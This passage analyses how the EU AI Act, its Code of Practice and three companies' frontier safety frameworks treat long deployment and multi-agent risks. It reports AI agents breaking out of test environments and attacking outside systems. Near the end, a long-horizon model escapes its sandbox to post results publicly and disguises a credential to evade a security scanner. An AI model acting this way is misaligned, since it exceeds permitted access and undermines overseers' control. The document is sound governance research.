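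These reports cannot show how common a failure is, because the Code does not call on companies to report the number of sessions alongside the number of incidents. Ten incidents in 10 million sessions suggest a very different rate from ten in 10,000. A model could also become steadily less reliable for months without causing an incident serious enough to report.

The deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, so a company that searches carefully for incidents has more to report. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Code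 directs signatories to search for incidents, including in media reports and research papers, but does not specify how many of their own records they have to check.

It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI notified the Commission about the attack on Hugging Face, a spokesperson confirmed in EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. It did not file a formal report on a related incident involving RubyGems, a platform for software developers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* describes this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act's reporting threshold is not entirely clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

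### An unchanged model after a year

A hypothetical case shows how these duties fit together. A signatory tests a model on tasks of up to two hours, releases it in March and never changes it. At first, customers use it for coding jobs that take an hour. By September many leave it working for a day, and by the following March for a week, with files where it stores notes for itself. The longest common task is then 84 times as long as the longest test.

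This change could matter for safety because a two-hour test may well end before the software first compresses the agent's history, and safety instructions can get lost during compression.

If the company runs its own coding product, it has to monitor the model there, and it would almost certainly notice tasks getting longer. How much it learns about the model's behaviour in those tasks depends on what it chose to monitor. If it counts only crashes and complaints, it may know that customers run the model for a week but not how the model behaves late in those runs.

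The six-monthly update is due in September. If the company has released a much stronger model over the summer, it may not have to provide a scheduled update for the old one. If the old model is still among its best, the company could argue that the first exception applies because identical software has the same capabilities, propensities and affordances as before.

The AI Office could reasonably answer that argument by pointing to the Code, which lists access to additional tools and an increase in the computing power a model uses while it works among the ways a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances can change. A model with a new memory file and a week to work arguably has both an additional tool and more computing power. The Code also lists a model's degree of autonomy among "affordances and other" sources of risk, without specifying which sources are affordances. If autonomy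 is one, the model's affordances have clearly changed.

Propensities are harder to settle. Suppose the model starts ignoring safety instructions after running for 100 hours. The company could say the model always had this tendency and nobody had run it long enough to find out. Even if that is right, it could excuse the company only from the scheduled update. There would still be a separate reason to update the report, because the discovery would suggest that the original assessment was inaccurate.

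The Code lists a material change in use as an example of a reason to update, so this change may require an update even without such a discovery. The company might respond that its safety argument does not depend on task length. If it accepted the risk of biological weapons because the model lacked essential knowledge, an extra six days of coding may not affect that argument much. But if it relied on the model's inability to carry out a long cyberattack without help, two-hour tests would no longer support its case, and the new assessment would need evidence from longer tasks.

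The company also has to review its safety framework at the end of the year, since signatories must do this at least every 12 months. The review covers how people are using the company's models and how they will probably use them over the next year. It might well lead to longer tests, but it is a review of the company's procedures, and the company could complete it without new data on this model.

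The Code can require evidence from long deployment in this case, and on the better reading it probably does, at least for risks that grow with the length of a task. But the company makes the first judgement about whether anything has changed. If it decides that no update is due, the AI Office receives no new report and may have no reason to ask for one. A simple rule, such as repeating the main tests at the task lengths customers use, would remove much of this discretion, but the Code does not include one.

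### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now request information and evaluate models itself. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, according to WSGR Data Advisor, so some of the models that have been in use longest are the last to face the full rules.

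The first requests for information went out within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, gives 29 August, but this is probably too late, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed them in a Euractiv interview published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

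The question about monitoring shows that the Commission considers the period after release part of its job. Public accounts do not show how much monitoring it would accept as appropriate. *KI-Angriffe* reports that Virkkunen later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients. The Chinese companies matter here because Article 55 applies to any provider with a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it signed the Code.

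The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. In principle, the AI Office could use them to run a model for weeks or to repeat a test months after release, though the reported plans mention neither. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which several civil-society groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

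In the autumn, the Commission concentrated on the summer's security incidents. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details in October, and by late November it had asked for further information. According to Uuk, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answer could affect what counts as adequate monitoring after release, because the Code suggests examining a model's hidden reasoning as one method. That method becomes less useful if a model can do more of its work without writing its reasoning down.

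These incidents happened while the companies were evaluating models internally, so they are an imperfect test of the rules on deployment. Lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act applies to such incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Hardwareluxx reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Resolving that dispute would not settle how long a company has to observe a model already on sale.

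In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

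## How the EU rules treat interactions between AI systems

The Code of Practice names collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of serious risk, but it does not explicitly call for tests with another developer's system. A provider can also leave interaction out at several points in its risk assessment without clearly breaching the Code. The AI Act's separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending, include a duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems. This duty will have little effect before December 2027 and does not cover agents that handle ordinary buying and selling.

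### Where the Code mentions interaction

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider when identifying the risks their model poses. The listed propensities include "colluding" with other AI systems, and mis-coordination or conflict with them. A further list, on the setting in which a model is used, includes access to other AI systems as tools and interactions with other AI systems. The Code does not distinguish here between a company's own systems and those of other developers, so these entries include interactions between different developers' systems.

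Measure 5.1 includes techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" among its examples of safety mitigations, such as ways of identifying models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A signatory must have safeguards appropriate to the risk, but it can choose others instead, such as filtering its model's outputs. A communication protocol is also of little use until other developers adopt it, and no signatory can make that happen alone.

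These passages only mention interaction. Whether they lead anyone to produce evidence depends on the risk assessment.

### How an interaction risk can drop out

Signatories start by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and critical infrastructure. A company might list the risk that agents from several developers will react to each other and destabilise a market. It would then examine the nature and sources of that risk and decide whether it counts as systemic.

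The company may be able to drop the risk at this point, because the Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely along the value chain. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter consider the link to capabilities the core of the definition. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they urge the Commission to clarify that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

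Many interaction risks are not obviously specific to advanced AI models. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes how pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market began reacting to each other and prices rose without any explicit coordination. If ordinary pricing software can cause this harm, a company can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. The AI Office could reply that only advanced models can negotiate in plain language, hide an agreement or take over purchasing in thousands of markets.

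The experiments don't show whether interaction risks grow with capability, because the most capable model in *Aligning AI Teams* had very different results on the two tasks.

Interaction between AI systems is also not one of the four risks that every assessment must cover. Once a company decides that an interaction risk is not systemic, it has no duty to analyse it further unless new information changes that decision.

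If the company keeps the risk in its assessment, it has to write scenarios describing how the harm could happen. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". A company might therefore describe two copies of its own model colluding without considering how its model could interact with a competitor's.

The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and for enough time to do them. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks, which would be long enough for a 15-day simulation like *Emergence World*. But the company could use only copies of its own model in the simulation, and a test like that would have missed the violations that a Claude agent committed in the mixed town.

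Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally using its capability tiers. These work fairly well for biological weapons, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge can't pass it on. They work less well for collusion, because models that are able to collude might never do so, and two models with very little skill might still drive up a price.

Measure 4.1 allows companies to use criteria other than tiers if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four specified risks. For example, a company could decide not to release a model if prices rose above a set level in more than 1% of simulated markets that included competitors' agents. Release would then depend on multi-agent evidence, but the company would have to choose such a criterion itself.

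### The case for a stricter reading

If an interaction risk meets the Act's definition, a company has to analyse it and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, even if the risk is missing from the list of four. The Code's introductory principles also call on signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify risks. A company whose customers run a few thousand agents today, but will probably run millions next year, should therefore consider how millions of agents might affect each other.

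Interaction can also be relevant to the four specified risks, which every signatory must assess. One of these is loss of human control, which could result if agents from different companies helped each other avoid being shut down. Signatories must also consider serious incidents involving similar models. OpenAI's agents acted together in July 2026, so an assessment of loss of control that considers only a single agent is now hard to defend. The incident provides weaker grounds for demanding tests across developers, because all the agents were OpenAI's.

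Since loss of control is a specified risk, the company must use capability tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. A drawback of this route is that the company can choose whether to include the model's propensity to collude in those tiers.

The best argument for requiring tests with other developers' systems comes from Appendix 3.2. Tests must match the context in which the company expects people to use the model, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. The company has to consider the products it is planning, as well as existing products that use similar models if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The Code counts other AI systems among the tools a model may have access to, so a company that expects its model to direct another developer's agent should include that agent, or an equivalent, in its tests.

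This argument is convincing when both systems are part of the same product, such as a bank's assistant that delegates searches to a supplier's agent. It is weaker when the agents belong to separate products. Appendix 3.2 refers to "integrations into AI systems", and a seller's agent is not integrated into the buyer's system. But the Code also calls for test results that represent behaviour outside the test. A company that markets a model for negotiating with other firms' agents would struggle to meet that standard without testing it against any of them. The company has a better case for leaving out such interactions if they are only incidental to the product.

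Even on the stricter reading, each company is responsible only for its own model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring that it is adequate. The Code requires each provider to allocate these within its own organisation, with outside auditors where appropriate, so it creates no role shared between providers.

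### What the Commission says about agents

In its published answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission says that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover AI agents, so the existing rules apply and agents are not a separate legal category. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

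For models with systemic risk, the Commission points to several passages of the Code that deal with agents, including the safe-ecosystem techniques in Measure 5.1, the entry on interactions with other AI systems, and the requirement to match the expected context of use. This supports the stricter reading, because the Commission treats these passages as part of a provider's duty to manage risk. But the Commission does not explain what kind of test would satisfy them, and it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, so more specific expectations may follow.

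Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. For example, they find that its robustness requirement for high-risk systems concentrates on technical redundancy, while agents can also fail because their objectives gradually shift or because a problem emerges only after long interaction with the real world. They also point out that only model providers have to address misuse, while companies that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties.

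Enforcement so far has focused on matters other than interactions between AI systems. Break-ins at outside organisations prompted the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office's questions about monitoring could still reveal evidence of interaction between different companies' agents.

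### Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply to a finished system and depend on its use. Annex III lists sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit assessment, critical infrastructure, and pricing in life and health insurance. A separate high-risk category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Where relevant, this monitoring must include an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. This is the clearest requirement in the EU rules to gather information about interaction, and it means that at least one regime requires such evidence. But the article does not specify what the analysis should contain, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is relevant.

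Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces the definition, which covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* lists these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report an incident when it has established a causal link to its system or considers one reasonably likely. It generally has 15 days from learning of the incident, and less time for deaths and some other cases.

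On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on this duty (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz object that the draft assumes each incident is a single event with a single responsible system. Besides the fuel market, they cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They want the guidelines to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and that harm can build up over many events. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on interaction between AI systems, so they have a professional interest in the subject.

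The criticism is fair, but the Act could cover more incidents between AI systems than the critics suggest. Under the Act, a system can lead to harm "indirectly", so two providers might each have to report the same event if both their systems contributed. But each provider must first suspect its own system, and it may see nothing to report if its agent responded normally to strange behaviour by another agent.

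Better guidelines would also do little about the critics' main examples. Annex III doesn't list fuel pricing or share trading as high-risk uses, and it is doubtful whether higher prices count as serious harm to property. Guidelines can explain the Act's definitions but can't add uses or harms to them.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also complain that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. This is less of a problem for the most capable models, because signatories of the Code must tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels.

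The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December, so there is no sign yet that the criticism has changed the text.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The main high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

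The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report incidents formally began in August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the duties to report incidents and analyse interactions probably cover no systems. The Commission's guidelines on classifying systems were also still in draft on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

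Systems already in use when the rules start may be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer could introduce a pricing system in November 2027 and avoid these duties for years, as long as it did not significantly change the design. If competitors replaced all their pricing systems with AI agents in the meantime, the insurer's unchanged system would be interacting with completely different ones.

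The European Union's changes could also divide the evidence about a single incident. If a company developed both an AI system and the model it is built on, its incident reports generally go to the AI Office. Other providers report to national authorities. When two agents cause harm together, one report could therefore go to the AI Office and the other to a national authority. The AI Office has to forward its report to the authority in the country where the provider is based, but the other report may have gone to an authority in a different country.

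The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This guidance could make the monitoring duty more precise by explaining what an analysis of interaction between AI systems should contain. The Omnibus also includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the list does not set any tests for agents.

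### Two purchasing agents and one price

Imagine two manufacturers whose AI agents are trying to buy the same scarce chip. The agents run on models from different developers, both of which have signed the Code. Each agent may spend up to €200 per chip, and whenever the other agent outbids it, it raises the price by 2%. If bidding starts at €100, the price after n raises is:

100 × 1.02^n

After 35 raises, the price is €199.99. The next raise would exceed the limit, so the bidding stops at almost exactly double the starting price.

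If a tester had tried either agent against a rival that bids €100 and then stops, the agent would have made one sensible raise to €102. A simple script that always outbids the agent would have exposed the problem.

The model developers would have to test for this only if they considered it a systemic risk. The price of one chip probably doesn't have a significant impact on the EU market, but the impact could be significant if similar agents were buying goods in thousands of markets. The developers could still argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, since a very simple program could also raise its bids by 2%.

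The high-risk rules would not require the manufacturers to test for it, because Annex III does not list purchasing among its uses. Dziennik.pl's *Agent AI sam kupuje, rezerwuje i wysyła wiadomości* points out that an agent's autonomy and access to tools do not automatically make it high-risk.

Monitoring might not reveal much either, especially if the manufacturers built the agents themselves. Even a developer that reviewed every action would see only its own model's 17 or 18 raises, all within the agent's instructions. Each manufacturer would see the other's bids but could mistake them for strong demand. The seller would see the whole sequence, but neither the Act nor the Code requires a seller to report it, and the seller benefits from the higher price.

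Since the agents are not high-risk systems, nobody would have to file a report under Article 73. The model developers might have to report under the Code if the bidding led to serious harm to property, but paying too much for chips probably doesn't qualify. If the shortage stopped a company from repairing ventilators and a patient died, the Code's duty to report deaths could apply, because it covers indirect involvement. Both developers' reports would then go to the AI Office, which could combine the two accounts. But the 10-day deadline starts only when a developer learns of its model's involvement, and the developer might never connect a hospital death with a chip auction.

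Contract and product-liability law could determine who pays for the damage, as Dziennik.pl notes. Liability might give the companies a reason to be careful, but it would not require anyone to gather evidence about the two agents beforehand.

The duties would be stronger if the agents were setting health-insurance premiums. Suppose two insurers' agents each matched the other's increases. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of each new pricing system will have to monitor it and analyse relevant interactions. A provider would struggle to argue that a competitor's pricing agent is irrelevant when its own system constantly reacts to that agent.

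The providers' duty to report an incident would still depend on the harm. A general rise in premiums might not qualify, but a rise that unlawfully excluded disabled customers could count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. To find out how the increases began, each provider would probably need the other's records, and Article 72 gives it no right to them. The Omnibus strengthened the duty to share information along the supply chain, and according to Legal 500, providers of high-risk systems now need written agreements with their suppliers of models, tools and components. That duty would not help two competing insurers, because neither supplies the other.

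## What company safety frameworks commit developers to show

The frontier safety frameworks published by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all make release depend mainly on tests of what a single model can do, and none calls for tests with another developer's systems. They differ more on evidence from long use. Anthropic has promised to report on all its public models every three to six months, while Google and OpenAI mainly reassess a model when they change it or how they offer it.

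The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the three. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document but does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

These frameworks cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companies handle lesser harms under other policies, so a company may still run a test that its framework leaves out. But the frameworks are where the companies explain publicly what would stop a release.

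### Dangers that have a threshold

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. For example, a model reaches High for biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

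Google has similar thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026, it added lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control.

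Anthropic has four thresholds, which cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The misalignment threshold depends partly on how AI systems are used. Systems reach it when they have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, and people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. An unchanged model could therefore cross this threshold if people came to rely on it more and gave it more access.

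No company has a threshold for harm that arises when several developers' systems react to each other. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger help to explain why. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Suppose purchasing agents from several developers slowly drove up prices in thousands of markets, at a cost of $300 billion. That would be severe by OpenAI's definition, but the damage would build up gradually, and people could probably limit it by switching the agents off. The danger would also fail the "measurable" criterion until someone developed a good test for it, and OpenAI would not have to develop a test for a danger it was not tracking.

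OpenAI partly avoids this circularity by keeping a second list, of "research categories", for which it promises to develop better tests. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Another is undermining safeguards, which includes a model colluding with the AI models meant to oversee it. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own, but they can add to what OpenAI has to show about a model that has already reached a threshold in one of the three tracked areas.

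### What prompts a new assessment

METR counts a timetable for evaluations, including after deployment, among the common elements of company frameworks. The three companies have chosen quite different triggers.

Google carries out a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google typically checks for such improvements after a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. This rule doesn't require a new assessment of a model that Google hasn't changed, even if people start using the model very differently.

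OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards do not address. That includes new frontier models, much more capable agents (even if only employees use them) and significant changes in deployment conditions. The framework's examples of such changes are all things OpenAI would do itself, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding an important feature. Customers gradually giving a model longer tasks might also count, but that would be up to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that decides unclear cases.

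Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, at least in misalignment and automated research. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that it is using a significantly riskier one internally.

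In the earlier example, a company tests a model on two-hour tasks, releases it in March and never changes it, but customers later start leaving it running for a week. If Anthropic had made the model, it would have to cover it in at least two Risk Reports during the model's first year. It could not leave the model out because of its age, as a company sometimes can in the six-monthly updates under the EU Code. If Google or OpenAI had made the model, the company could reasonably conclude that its framework required no new capability assessment.

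| Company | What prompts a new assessment | Role of evidence from public use | Tests with other developers' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Included "as appropriate" with test results | No clause |
| Google | A new model, or a version with materially greater capabilities | Reviewed "as appropriate"; may lead to an updated assessment | No clause |
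| OpenAI | A new model or agent, or a significant change in deployment | Can prompt a review of safeguards | No clause |

One of Google's commitments is more like Anthropic's. Once a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment, Google will reassess that risk periodically, taking into account the model's propensities and the company's defences. An unchanged model would still get these reviews, but the framework does not specify how often.

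Testing on a fixed schedule can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic originally had to run its full evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it changed this to every six months of accumulated improvements, or sooner if the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. According to the changelog, the shorter interval led teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also reports that one set of evaluations finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods. A week-long test of an agent would be even harder to fit into a short cycle.

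### What a Risk Report has to contain

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and how well they work. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it gives a reason.

Anthropic's policy requires its reports to include the results of capability evaluations and of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Reports include other evidence "as appropriate", so Anthropic could add a month of graded customer conversations but does not have to. The policy sets no minimum length for the tests and does not require new ones for each report. A report in September could rely on the same two-hour tests as a report in March, as long as Anthropic still considered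 them good evidence.

In the report, Anthropic must also explain any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described last time and how it affected the level of risk. It must also review any decisions it made between reports to use risky models internally, and discuss whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This second requirement is one of the few in the three frameworks under which a developer must check an earlier decision against later experience, although it covers only internal use.

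For misaligned systems, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its AI will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a global catastrophe. At first, the developer may be able to argue that the systems are not capable enough. As that gets harder, the argument will probably have to combine several other things:

- limits on what the AI can access, and reviews of the code it writes
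- tests showing that it cannot commit sabotage unnoticed
- monitoring of how it behaves inside the company
- evidence that it has no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users

Long deployment could supply much of the evidence about monitoring and propensity. But by the rule of three, even a million internal sessions without sabotage would be consistent with a sabotage rate of up to about 3 per million, so a developer would still need to show that its safeguards could stop a rare attempt.

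This argument is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee it will. One reason Anthropic gives for the argument is that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. That is also a good reason to want evidence from real use, where a model has less cause to suspect it is being tested.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, complicates this a little. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works heed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. But models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, even if they were a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave.

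### When outsiders review the reports

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely.

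That is a very high bar. A model well below it could run in customers' businesses for a year without triggering a mandatory review, even if Anthropic redacted much of the report about it. Version 3.4 also specifies that AI does not meet the bar if it only keeps progress from slowing. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review of any report, and Anthropic has a general aim of making public reviews normal practice.

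When a review happens, the reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see almost everything and publish their own comments, including on whether the report has enough information to support its assessment. A reviewer could point out, for example, that two-hour tests provide little evidence about week-long tasks.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British AI governance institute GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. This matters more for evidence from use than for test results, because an outsider with access to a model can repeat a test, but only the company and its customers have records of what the model did in use.

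### Models below every threshold

If a model reaches none of Google's thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe or significant harm. Similarly, if a model scores below the set levels on automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High capability threshold and recommend no further action.

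Like the capability tiers in the EU Code, this works fairly well for biological weapons. Both companies also try to find the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and treats the result of any single assessment as a minimum. Google gives the model suitable tools and extra computing power, and sets earlier "alert thresholds" that leave room for the model to improve before the next assessment. These precautions would detect some of the extra ability a model gains from working on a task for longer.

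These capability thresholds would not detect a change in what a model tends to do. An agent that loses track of its safety instructions after several days has not become more capable, so it is no closer to any of the thresholds. The same is true of two agents that provoke each other. Google's rule would accept both agents without requiring evidence about how they behave together.

Google could answer that a model without dangerous capabilities cannot do severe damage, whatever its tendencies. That is probably true of most single agents, but it is less certain for large numbers of agents with access to money or infrastructure, because small contributions from each could add up to severe damage. Google continues to look for other areas of severe risk and could add a threshold for this risk.

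Google and OpenAI treat the risk of harmful manipulation differently. Google has a tentative threshold for a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions". Testing for this would require more than one question and answer, though Google does not specify how many. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, says that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The main evidence about this risk would then come from use, but the document does not commit OpenAI to measuring any particular rate or reviewing a set number of conversations.

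### Two thresholds in practice

The thresholds have become harder to apply as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research in an earlier version of its policy. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

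OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra, then unreleased. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

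The *Preparedness Framework* calls for OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but the update was not ready, so it set out the necessary safeguards in its announcement about Astra. The threshold caused a pause, as intended, but OpenAI decided what would satisfy the condition at about the same time as it applied it.

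*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework doesn't commit the company to much because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. A requirement for six months of records from use would have the same weakness if no finding in them counted as a failure.

### Evidence from the companies' own use

The frameworks do call for evidence from months of real use in one area, the automation of AI research. OpenAI considers self-improvement Critical if, for example, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google has a threshold for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" to well above historical rates. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, models that would normally improve 9-fold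 in a year would instead make two years of progress and improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

No test before release can fully establish whether a model has reached these thresholds, so companies have to watch what happens when their own researchers use it. They would learn how fast research is moving, but not necessarily how safely the models behave. A company could find that research had doubled in pace without knowing whether its agents ignore instructions late in a long task. The thresholds do show that a company can define a limit in terms of months of records.

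Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It would publish the noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports. These logs would be a good source of deployment-time evidence, but only about work inside Anthropic. The plan is part of Anthropic's safety roadmap, and the company describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

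OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access, monitored what the model did, and soon saw failures that its tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, the model disguised a password-like credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look harmless, and what the model was doing was clear only from the whole sequence.

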